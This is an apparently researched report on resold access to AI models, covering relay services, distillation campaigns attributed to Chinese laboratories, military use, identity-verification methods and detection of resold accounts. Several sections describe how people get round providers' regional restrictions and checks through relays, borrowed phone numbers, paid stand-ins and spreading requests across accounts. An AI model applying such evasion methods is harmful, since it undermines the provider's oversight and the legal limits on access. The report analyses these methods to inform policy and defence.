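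China's Ministry of State Security warned in June 2026 that relays store users' data on their own servers, sometimes without proper encryption, and that some may keep the data without permission and resell it to model developers for training, according to Global Times' *China's top state security authority warns of privacy and data risks*. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) covers the same warning, so the two articles amount to one source. Global Times, a state newspaper, gives no example of a sale, and the ministry has its own reasons to discourage people from sending Chinese data abroad.

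Qian says nobody has verified whether relay operators routinely harvest and sell logs, or to whom. She reports that several Chinese developers describe log sales as the real source of profit, and that collections of Claude's outputs circulate online with no clear origin. But later in the same article she writes that relay users' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets", a stronger claim than her evidence supports.

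Two other publications dropped the caveat without offering new evidence. Tom's Hardware, reporting on Qian's article, lists the resale of prompts and outputs among the reasons relay prices stay low. Lawfare also states as fact that relays sell logs to Chinese model makers.

The claim is plausible, because real coding sessions are valuable training data and a relay operator could copy them at almost no cost. A researcher could test it by sending distinctive invented text through several relays and then searching for that text in the datasets on sale. A match would prove that at least one relay had leaked or sold its logs. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence against the claim, because private buyers have no reason to publish what they bought.

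The programmer in Chengdu should assume that a stranger has a copy of her employer's code, whether or not anyone has bought it.

### Altered answers and sudden closure

A relay can also change an answer before passing it on, and nothing in its design prevents this. This is a serious danger with coding agents, which may run the commands they receive. The Ministry of State Security warned that attackers could use relays to put malicious code on users' computers, steal login details and cloud keys, or install remote-control software. Global Times gives no confirmed case of such an attack.

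Loss of service is better documented. Two of the four services that closed did so while Zhang and colleagues were taking measurements. A researcher halfway through an experiment would have had to start again elsewhere, and nobody could later repeat the work through the same service. The services that stayed open were often erratic, with response times that varied more than twice as much as the official API's in 17 of 48 comparisons.

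A customer who has paid in advance may also lose her balance when a relay closes. Most of these operators don't disclose who they are, so she may not know whom to ask for a refund. If she paid in cryptocurrency, no bank can reverse the payment. To complain to Anthropic, she would have to admit that she had been using Claude from a country where the company doesn't offer it.

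## What resold access has been used for

### Ordinary work

The customers whom researchers and journalists have traced mostly use resold models for ordinary work, such as writing code, running experiments and building products. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the market these customers make up.

The 187 papers that Zhang and colleagues found are the best evidence, because anyone can check in the code which service it called. Of the conference papers they searched whose code used a language model through an API, 23% relied on an undocumented relay. This shows how common relays are among researchers, but it doesn't show what share of relay customers are researchers, because a relay would appear in the search the same way whether its customers were all researchers or almost all spammers.

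The direct harm from ordinary use seems small. A student in Shanghai who debugs her coursework with Claude uses some of the provider's computing time, and she bears most of the other risks herself, since the relay may keep her data or give her the wrong model.

Ordinary customers can indirectly cause harm, because their requests help hide other people's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect.

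### How laboratories collect training data

Providers and US officials worry most about distillation, in which a laboratory writes many prompts that exercise a particular skill, then trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A Chinese laboratory that distils Claude, however, breaks Anthropic's terms and also has to get round its regional restriction.

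Anthropic describes several variations. Some laboratories had Claude produce tens of thousands of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from a score. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had Claude supply such scores by grading answers against a rubric. It also had Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, since a worked solution can teach a method as well as a result. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its models to avoid censored topics.

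A single prompt of this kind can look harmless. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, as an office worker might. The prompt became suspicious only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow skill.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It claimed high confidence in its attributions, based on IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases other companies' observations of the same activity.

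Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its launch.

OpenAI also accused DeepSeek that month. Defense One (2026) quotes OpenAI's letter to a congressional committee, which described "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other American companies. None of the three laboratories had publicly responded to Anthropic's claims when TechInformed reported on them.

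In a White House memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused foreign organisations "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, but named no companies (PBS, 2026). China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the campaign against distillation reveals American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models.

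In a letter dated 10 June, Anthropic made a larger accusation against operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. The letter alleged more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The operators targeted software engineering and the reasoning that agents use to carry out tasks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

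Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* later reported 151 million queries for Alibaba, citing Anthropic's September threat report. The two totals may cover different periods or count different things, so they don't show that the campaign grew fivefold.

The most detailed government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September. The agencies added StepFun and Z.AI to the four companies Anthropic had accused. They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

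China's government has rejected such accusations and argues that American companies do similar things, according to NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*. In July, Moonshot denied that it had built its Kimi K3 model through distillation and credited its own innovations. The denial concerned only that model and did not address Anthropic's earlier claim that Moonshot's staff were behind hundreds of fraudulent accounts.

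### What outsiders can check

The providers and agencies hold nearly all the evidence. Anthropic has shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud companies and the authorities, who can compare them with their own records. Its public post contains none of the underlying records, so an independent researcher can't repeat the attribution.

Some of the agencies' dates conflict with public release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give.

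The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed a relay or a false account to use it. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they suggest that the agencies compiled the lists carelessly.

The claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 is only just consistent with the dates. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot was already defending K3 in late July. A laboratory could probably use new data that quickly in the last stages of training, especially if it could redirect its requests as fast as MiniMax did.

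The agencies' claim about the Chinese government is weaker. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies present no direct evidence that the state directed the activity, and only infer that the government knew about it. Even if a government knows about a company's conduct, it may not have ordered it.

These accusations are not independent confirmations of each other. For example, the agencies repeat the story of MiniMax's 24-hour switch, which Anthropic had already published. OpenAI's letter is better corroboration because OpenAI has its own records, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic was also asking the government for help against distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June.

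Even so, Anthropic's account is specific, and OpenAI's is broadly consistent with it about DeepSeek. Large-scale distillation probably took place, though how much of it each company did is less certain.

### Exchanges per account

Dividing the exchanges by the accounts gives a rough idea of how these campaigns worked.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
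| Three laboratories, February disclosure | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 670 |
| Moonshot alone | over 3.4 million | "hundreds" | roughly 3,400 to 17,000 |
| DeepSeek and MiniMax together | over 13.1 million | at least 23,000 | about 570 or less |
| Alibaba, June letter | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 1,150 |

The exchange figure for DeepSeek and MiniMax is the sum of Anthropic's separate counts for the two. Their account figure is the total of 24,000 minus at most 1,000 for Moonshot, assuming that Moonshot shared no accounts with them. If that assumption holds, Moonshot averaged at least six times as many requests per account as the other two campaigns. The overall average of 670 requests per account therefore doesn't describe any of the three laboratories well.

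Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted 45 days, so its accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day each if they all stayed open throughout. If each lasted only a week before Anthropic closed it, the average would be about 165 a day. A programmer with a coding agent could easily send that many, so a daily limit per account low enough to stop a campaign like this would also affect honest customers.

The average doesn't show how long accounts lasted, how much text each exchange contained, or what else the accounts did. For example, an account in a shared network may have sent 600 requests for a laboratory and 6,000 for students. The average also doesn't show how many people were involved, since one operator can run thousands of accounts.

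### How much distillation helped

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, and infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak because volume alone doesn't determine how much a company gained. Large language models usually train on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be a small part of the total. But a small number of good worked solutions, used late in training, can improve a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text.

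Anthropic claims more cautiously that the laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. A company could test this by training the same model with and without the distilled data, but outsiders can't. They can see that two models give similar answers, but that might be because both companies trained on the same public text.

The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million, because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of its February total. Even at $1 each, which is probably far too high, these would have cost about $150,000, or less than 3% of $5.6 million. The agencies give no estimate of their own, but they may have in mind much heavier use of other providers' models, or what American companies spent to develop the capabilities.

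In his memo, Kratsios warned that distilled products could "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A model can do well on tests that resemble its distilled training data and still be worse at unfamiliar work. The American company may lose sales anyway if customers choose by benchmark scores and price.

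Distillation could also make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain. Anthropic argues that a model trained on Claude's answers is unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards, and that publishing its weights would put it beyond any government's control. Just Security, a law and policy site, cites research suggesting that distillation can leave a model capable but less restricted. The risk is plausible, but Anthropic's February post gives no example of a real attack that used a distilled model.

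MiniMax is accused of distilling Claude, but according to the agencies, its staff also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for their own software development, as ordinary customers do.

### Military research

Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers had used OpenAI and Anthropic models to develop defence systems (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). NDTV's version of the report describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more military-linked cases.

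In one paper, researchers in a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing wanted an AI system for working with sensitive source code. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and used the summaries to train a Chinese model intended to run entirely inside military networks. That model would have kept working even if the account used to access GPT-3.5 had later been closed.

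Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training examples for a program that classifies social media posts for monitoring and content moderation.

These papers are unusually good evidence of use, because the researchers published descriptions of their own work. They are much weaker evidence of harm from evasion, because GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were old models by 2026 and researchers can now download better ones. A paper that names a model also doesn't show whether the researchers used a relay, a colleague's account abroad, or someone else's collection of the model's answers.

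Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Tom's Hardware describes two of the military cases. In one, a user drafted specifications for a system to defend ships against torpedoes and prepared a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. The user posed as a manufacturer in the American defence sector, but Anthropic believes the person was associated with a Chinese defence company that wanted to supply the navy.

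In the other case, a researcher in China used Claude to develop about 16 pieces of software for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. One default scenario contained 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and missile batteries. This use is more worrying than a summary of source code, because the software was meant to help choose military targets. But the case doesn't establish that the software worked well or that China's armed forces adopted it.

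A user can falsely claim to be eligible by posing as an American manufacturer, without using a reseller. Anthropic's cases therefore show that its regional restriction failed to keep these users out, but not how much relays contributed.

### Crime and other misuse

Anthropic's September report also covers cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, and biological misuse. These cases should not all be counted as harm from resold access, because a fraudster in a supported country can open an account directly.

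Evasion caused a harm only if the offender used access the provider would have refused and the model gave help the offender couldn't easily have got elsewhere. Published cases seldom establish both. According to Bloomberg, for example, the forum members who used Claude Mythos Preview had unauthorised access to a restricted model but didn't use it for cyberattacks.

The shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that such crimes are rare. An investigator who traces a scam to an AI account may find a stand-in who has never heard of the scam, or a relay whose operator has no reason to help. Threat reports also describe only activity a provider noticed.

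### Consumers, distillers and the purpose of relays

US officials mostly describe relays as a tool for distillation. The three agencies present "transfer stations" as a way for Chinese AI companies to get round regional limits, evade safeguards and hide where their requests come from. Qian describes a wide consumer market that distillers also use. Lawfare calls the trade sophisticated and profitable, and predicts that US efforts to disrupt it will have a limited effect.

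The two descriptions can both be true, because the agencies don't claim that distillers are a relay's only customers. But it matters for policy who buys most of the access. If a few laboratories do, finding them could remove most of the traffic, but if millions of ordinary users do, closing relays will mainly inconvenience people who want help with their work.

Both descriptions could also be right, depending on whether one counts customers or requests. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day. If a relay network carried all of it and also served 1,000 ordinary customers who each sent 50 requests a day, the laboratory would be about one customer in a thousand but would send 93% of the requests.

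The result depends heavily on the number of ordinary customers. If 80,000 people used Claude through relays at the same rate, they would send 4 million requests a day, and the Alibaba campaign would account for about 14% of the total. If only a tenth of them used Claude on a given day, the campaign's share would rise to about 62%. Nobody has published figures good enough to choose between these cases.

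Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing the total number of exchanges from the 20,000-account network and the share it attributed to distillation. It had to separate a laboratory's exchanges from other customers' requests in order to count them. One network might be unusual, so a random sample of all the accounts it closes for resale would be more informative. Outside auditors could classify the requests without publishing anyone's prompts.

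Relay operators' billing records would also help, because they would show whether a few customers buy most of the tokens. The time of day when tokens are used is less reliable evidence. Overnight use could indicate automated collection rather than students, but a programmer may also leave a coding agent running overnight.

To trace where all the data goes, investigators would need evidence of whether relays sell their logs, as well as a breakdown of who uses relays. Nobody has yet verified such sales, but if they happen, a student's coding session could become training data for a laboratory that never bought access to Claude.

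## Verifying who a customer is

A provider that wants to keep out resellers, distillers and barred companies must first find out who its customers are. Banks have done this for decades through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and whether the bank may serve it. AI companies now use many of the same methods.

### The steps of a KYC check

Suppose a software firm in Singapore wants an enterprise agreement with an AI provider. A thorough check would have six steps:

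1. The provider identifies the customer. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number, and says who is applying on its behalf.
2. It verifies those claims. It compares the firm's details with the official register, examines the applicant's ID, and confirms that he may act for the firm.
3. It establishes the beneficial owner by following shares and votes upwards until it reaches actual people.
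4. It screens the firm, its owners and its directors against sanctions lists and its own records of banned customers.
5. It rates the risk. An established accountancy firm that wants a chatbot needs few further questions. A month-old company that wants to spend $1 million needs many.
6. It checks again later, either on a schedule or when something changes, such as the firm's owner.

When OpenAI verifies a business, it may compare the customer's details with business or tax records, ask for proof of the applicant's authority, and run compliance or risk screening. Anthropic asks the person who verifies an organisation for their own photo ID as well as the organisation's details.

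Neither company lists owners' names among the things customers should have ready, although Anthropic bars firms with majority owners in unsupported regions. Both may ask for the names later or look them up. But company registers often list only the immediate shareholder, which may be another company, so a provider that skips the third step could easily miss a barred owner.

### What transfers from banking

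An AI provider can use passports, company registers, risk ratings and ownership thresholds in the same way a bank does. In many countries, banks must identify anyone who owns about a quarter or more of a business customer. A provider with the same rule would identify an owner with 30% of the shares, and could then ask whether that owner controls the company in some other way.

Banks and AI providers differ most in the information they receive after a customer opens an account. When someone pays a customer of another bank, the payment normally carries details of both the sender and the recipient. Each bank can screen both names and ask the other bank about its customer. An AI provider receives only a request and the credentials of the account that sent it. If the request came through a relay, the relay's position is roughly that of the other bank, but it has strong reasons not to answer questions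 about its customers.

Screening against sanctions lists is also less useful to an AI provider, because the lists name particular people and companies, while a regional restriction applies to everyone in a country. A programmer in Shanghai isn't on any list, and her name wouldn't reveal where she is.

A provider has one advantage over a bank: it can read each request, while a bank usually sees little more than an amount and a short reference. But a bank that discovers a fraud may be able to freeze whatever money is left in the account, whereas a provider can't take back its answers. If it discovers after a month that a laboratory has been distilling its model, it can close the account, but the laboratory keeps the data.

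Wybitul estimates that an ID check costs under $2. That is trivial for an enterprise customer, but could be more than a provider ever earns from someone who uses a free chatbot twice.

### What each method proves

The methods in this table check different facts about a customer, so someone can honestly pass one and still be ineligible. The costs are rough, and all except the ID check's are general estimates.

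| Method | What it proves | Cost | Whom it excludes | Evasion it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | The customer can receive messages at that number | Usually cents | People whose number is from an unsupported country | Borrowed or rented numbers |
| Payment card | The card's issuer approved a charge | Little beyond normal card fees | People without a bank card | Use of someone else's card |
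| ID with live selfie | The person on the ID took part in the check | Under $2, plus staff time for disputes | People without an accepted ID or a suitable phone | Paid stand-ins and later transfers |
| Company registration | A company with these details exists | Staff time, especially to trace owners | Informal groups and some sole traders | Front companies |
| Institutional sponsorship | A known organisation vouches for the user | Staff time at the sponsor | Independent researchers | Insiders who share access |
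| Hardware key | The person logging in has a particular device | Tens of dollars | People who can't afford or obtain one | False registration, or forwarding by the key's owner |
| Reusable private credential | A trusted issuer confirmed a fact, such as age or country | Little per use after the first check | People whom no issuer covers | Lent credentials and careless issuers |

Checking phone numbers is a cheap but crude way to verify a customer's location. According to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*, customers need a phone number from a supported location to log in. Someone who has moved from Moscow to Auckland but kept her Russian number fails this check, although she is now in a supported country. Her cousin in Moscow could pass it by borrowing a friend's New Zealand number.

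An ID check with a selfie is much stronger. The customer photographs a physical document and then takes a live picture of their face. Software compares the two faces and tests for liveness, meaning signs that a real person is in front of the camera rather than a photograph or recording. This establishes who completed the check, but not who will use the account afterward.

A hardware key partly fills that gap by tying later logins to a device. It works best alongside an ID check, because the key alone doesn't identify its owner.

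Sponsorship gives a third party a reason to care about the customer's conduct. If a university vouches for a student who then resells his access, the provider can threaten to cut off the whole department. Sponsorship makes sense for a restricted tier, but few universities would want to vouch for thousands of ordinary subscriptions.

### Credentials that reveal less

A reusable credential lets a customer prove a fact about herself to a company without showing it the underlying document. A government, bank or verification company inspects her ID once and gives her a digitally signed record, which she keeps on her phone. When a provider asks whether she lives in a supported country, her phone sends only that fact and evidence that the issuer confirmed it. Some designs use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

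Anthropic already uses a simpler system to check age. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, customers can either share an "over 18" attribute from an app made by Yoti, an age verification company, or show Yoti an ID. Yoti deletes the images and personal data as soon as it has checked their age, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. Customers still have to trust Yoti to delete the data.

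Checking age is an easy case because it doesn't matter if the same adult passes twice. To prevent a Sybil attack, the provider must also know whether a new customer already has an account. The credential can solve this by combining a secret on the customer's phone with the provider's name to produce a code. The customer would always have the same code at Anthropic, so Anthropic could recognise a second account or a banned customer who came back. Her code at OpenAI would be different, so the two companies couldn't use the codes to link their records.

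This would limit a stand-in to one account per provider, as long as the issuer never gave anyone two credentials, but she could still rent out that account. It would also make a serious crime harder to investigate, because the provider wouldn't know the customer's name. The issuer could keep a record for courts to open, but the customer would then have less privacy. For a restricted cyber model, the provider would probably want the name anyway.

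### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI launched organisation verification in April 2025 as a way to unlock its advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that each ID could verify only one organisation within 90 days. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, the research firm Forrester expected OpenAI's reasons to include blocking developers in hostile countries and tying each developer to one organisation. That was an outside guess, but it fits OpenAI's current limit of one account or organisation per person, which no longer mentions 90 days.

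OpenAI now asks for verification when a customer wants certain products, models or programmes. Some require a business check, some an identity check, and others both. Advertisers need only the business check. Approval for one product may not carry over to another.

A customer who fails verification can keep using whatever they already had. This rule is sensible because an honest developer who is refused by mistake goes without a new feature but keeps the tools she relies on. She has little chance of correcting the mistake, though. OpenAI says nobody can manually override a result, and it won't give further details of a decision. She can retry or appeal only if OpenAI offers that option in her case.

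OpenAI says it can't make exceptions when it asks users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services at all. Neither of its help pages on verification specifies how long OpenAI keeps the documents.

### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic introduced its ID and selfie checks in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported that they would apply in a "small number of cases". Persona, which carries out the checks, also provides age checks for ChatGPT and the gaming platform Roblox.

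Anthropic's help page mentions several triggers for identity checks: access to certain capabilities, routine "platform integrity checks", and other safety and compliance measures. In June, a spokesperson said the checks applied to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a chance to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). In November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that access from an unsupported region could also lead to a check.

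The Miami Herald points out that Anthropic hasn't explained exactly what gets an account flagged. The company has a good reason to keep the details private, since resellers would read them too. But it could tell a customer whether the problem was her location, her payment or her usage without revealing its thresholds.

The data collected to verify a customer can include their ID and the information on it, a photo or video of them, and a template of their facial geometry, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Persona holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic says its staff can view the records through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but that it doesn't copy or store the images itself.

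Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps this data. In an earlier version of its help page, Anthropic said Persona had to delete the data according to set limits, but it didn't publish those limits. CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users* found no specific retention periods in the privacy policy either, only a promise to keep personal data no longer than reasonably necessary.

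Customers get several attempts at the check, and those who still fail can contact Anthropic through a form. If Anthropic bans the account after the check, the customer can appeal to its Safeguards team. The earlier version of the help page listed possible reasons for such a ban, including creating an account from an unsupported location and being under 18. By August 2026, the page's only example was repeated violations of the usage policy or terms of service.

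### Passports and places of residence

In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. One said he lived in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before the ban, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). Other Russian passport holders reported similar problems in Georgia and Armenia.

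The user in Georgia published a letter from Anthropic's security team, which cited "a large number of signals" that violated its usage policy but didn't identify them. So the passport may not have been the only reason. Some users with Chinese passports had passed, which is also evidence against a simple ban by nationality. Meduza relied on the users' own accounts, and Anthropic hadn't commented.

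If Anthropic did rely heavily on the passport, it used the wrong evidence for its rule. Its policy restricts where customers are and who owns them, and Meduza found no mention of nationality or citizenship there. A passport shows citizenship, but a Russian citizen can live in Auckland.

A local driver's licence or residence permit would be better evidence of where someone lives than a passport. OpenAI explicitly accepts residence permits. Anthropic accepts driver's licences, so the man in New Zealand might have passed with a local one. Before banning someone over a passport, the provider could ask for one of these documents. This would still not help people who live abroad legally but have no local document yet.

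### How many honest customers a check flags

Even an accurate check can flag more honest customers than resellers, because there are so many more honest customers. The illustrative numbers below assume that a provider has a million customers, 1% of them resellers, and that its check catches 90% of the resellers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

| | Total | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
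| Resellers | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Honest customers | 990,000 | 19,800 | 970,200 |
| All customers | 1,000,000 | 28,800 | 971,200 |

Only about 31% of the flagged customers are resellers, so the provider would ban more than two honest customers for every reseller if it banned everyone it flagged.

Catching more resellers would barely improve this ratio. Even if the check caught 99% of them, resellers would be only a third of the flagged customers. But if it wrongly flagged 0.2% of honest customers instead of 2%, that would be only 1,980 customers, and 82% of all flagged customers would be resellers.

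When resellers use paid stand-ins, they make up a smaller share of the customers flagged. Suppose half the resellers use stand-ins who always pass, and the check catches 90% of the rest. It now flags 4,500 resellers and the same 19,800 honest customers, so less than a fifth of the customers flagged are resellers.

The provider can do better by checking only a group in which resellers are more common. Suppose 50,000 accounts have unusually heavy use, and 8,000 of them belong to resellers. With the original error rates, checking only this group flags 7,200 resellers and 840 honest customers. This catches 1,800 fewer resellers than checking everyone, but wrongly flags almost 19,000 fewer honest customers.

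Fewer honest customers lose their accounts if the provider asks flagged customers for ID instead of banning them. If 95% of the 19,800 wrongly flagged customers can and will show ID, 990 lose their accounts. Checking all 28,800 flagged customers costs at most about $58,000 at Wybitul's price, compared with up to $2 million for checking all one million customers.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Banned users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover every kind of violation, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the bans followed an identity check.

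Anthropic overturned about 11% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.4% of all bans. The share of all bans that were mistaken is probably between these figures. People who did nothing wrong are probably more likely to appeal, so 11% is too high an estimate for all bans. Some honest users must also have given up without appealing, so 0.4% is probably too low.

The true share of customers who are resellers is just as uncertain. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). That figure includes violations other than resale and doesn't show how many customers were involved. If 1% of customers brought in all of that revenue, they would have spent, on average, five to seven times as much as the average customer.

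### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, divorces and unpublished work. An identity check attaches a legal name and a face to the account that holds those conversations. Paying customers have often given their name already, but a face is different because they can't change it if someone steals the data.

Persona's record gives some grounds for concern. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes a security incident in which about 2,500 accessible files of Persona data were found on a US government-authorised server. The article adds that nobody has fully detailed how sensitive the files were. The messaging platform Discord chose Persona for age checks, then backed off after its users objected.

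Consent is also a weak defence here. Anthropic's privacy policy says the company collects the data if the user chooses to verify, but a customer who depends on Claude for work has little choice if she might otherwise lose her account.

Anthropic replies that it doesn't train its models on identity data, doesn't let anyone use the data for marketing, and collects only what it needs. These limits are useful, but they don't help much if someone breaks into Persona or a court orders the companies to hand over the records. Anthropic says it will disclose the data when the law requires it.

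A provider can check a document without keeping it. Roblox, another Persona customer, says it deletes users' images "immediately" after processing, according to the Miami Herald. Yoti's age checks for Anthropic work in a similar way. If no identity check kept the documents, a later breach would expose far less.

If a provider deletes identity documents immediately, a reviewer can't re-examine them, so a customer who appeals might have to submit theirs again. The provider also couldn't tell whether one stand-in had verified 50 accounts. It could detect this by storing a code made from each document number with a secret key. The same passport would always produce the same code, but someone who stole the codes without the key couldn't work out the passport numbers.

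Providers that collect facial geometry without proper consent also risk penalties in Illinois of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. A provider that did this to 1,000 people would owe between $1 million and $5 million if each person counted as one violation. Facebook settled a case under the same law for $650 million in 2021.

### The exclusion objection

Identity checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A refugee may have lost his passport, and a student may have only a temporary paper ID, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts. Both companies also refuse digital driver's licences. Anthropic used to let users take the selfie with a computer, but it now asks for a phone with a camera.

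Some of this exclusion comes from the restriction itself. A programmer in Moscow can't use Claude because Anthropic doesn't offer it in Russia, and a better identity check wouldn't change that. The rules apparently allow the Russian in New Zealand to use Claude, but the check may have wrongly excluded him.

Providers can help legitimate customers who fail the normal identity check by accepting other kinds of evidence. For example, a university could confirm that it employs a refugee, or a trained reviewer could look at several weaker documents together. Each exception also gives dishonest applicants another way in. Manual reviews cost more than automated ones, but the provider would need them only for this small group.

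Requiring ID only for some models can also limit what people lose when they can't verify their identity. If an advanced cyber model requires ID but a chatbot doesn't, someone without ID can still get help with a job application. An independent security researcher whose passport has expired still can't use the cyber model, but far fewer people lose access altogether.

### The market in identities

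Some critics argue that identity checks also create a market for getting around them, since nobody needs to pay a stranger to pass a face check until a provider requires one. Cheng found brokers who pay Indonesians to pass Claude's checks. These people may be worse off than if Anthropic had never introduced the checks, because their names are now on accounts they don't control.

Defenders of Anthropic's checks can fairly point out that the trade existed before the checks did. They can also point out that a stand-in adds to the buyer's costs, though how much this deters resellers depends on the price of replacement accounts. But neither point helps the stand-in, and a new source of demand can still expand an old market.

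The strongest reply is to require identity checks only for capabilities that could do serious harm. If ordinary accounts needed no ID, brokers would lose most of their customers. A restricted tier such as Anthropic's Red Team Access requires other evidence besides a genuine ID, and a broker can't buy that evidence from a villager for a few dollars.

This approach may not stop distillation, because the laboratories that Anthropic accused of it used thousands of accounts and didn't necessarily need a restricted tier. A provider could add a check for very heavy use, but an operator could stay below the threshold by spreading requests over more accounts. The provider would also have to enforce its regional restriction on ordinary accounts with weaker evidence, such as internet addresses and payment cards, so more people in unsupported countries would get through.

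Accepting that seems reasonable if the provider mainly wants to prevent serious misuse, since a student in Shanghai using an ordinary model poses little danger. It is much harder to accept if the provider wants to deny access to a whole country or protect itself from competitors.

Anthropic's checks on ordinary users don't fully follow this approach. In June, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said the verification policy was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout", according to The Next Web. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most honest customers, but brokers still have plenty of business because the accounts they supply are among the most likely to look suspicious.

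## Detecting resold accounts, and what a ban achieves

Stand-ins and front companies can pass an identity check at sign-up, so a provider often has to detect resale afterwards, from how people use the account. Anthropic told WIRED that identity verification is one of several detection systems it uses, and that it also works to disrupt proxy networks. The WIRED article, *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, says Chinese users often report sudden suspensions from Claude even after carefully hiding their location. The suspensions are correct under Anthropic's rules if these users are in China, and they suggest that the company checks more than a connection's apparent location.

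### Signs of resale

The most obvious sign of a resold account is more use than one person could produce. People need sleep, and most write in one or two languages and work on a few projects at a time. An account in a relay's pool might receive requests about a payroll program, a physics thesis and a legal letter within the same hour, and stay this busy all night.

Accounts used for distillation, by contrast, look odd because their requests are too similar. TryHackMe's *Anthropic reports data harvesting activity linked to Claude* describes heavy use of a few capabilities, repetitive prompts and coordinated accounts. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic has built classifiers (programs that sort requests into categories) and "behavioural fingerprinting" systems that recognise patterns of use. The systems look for coordinated activity across many accounts and for prompts that try to make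 Claude write out its reasoning. These patterns are harder to spot when the same accounts also serve ordinary customers.

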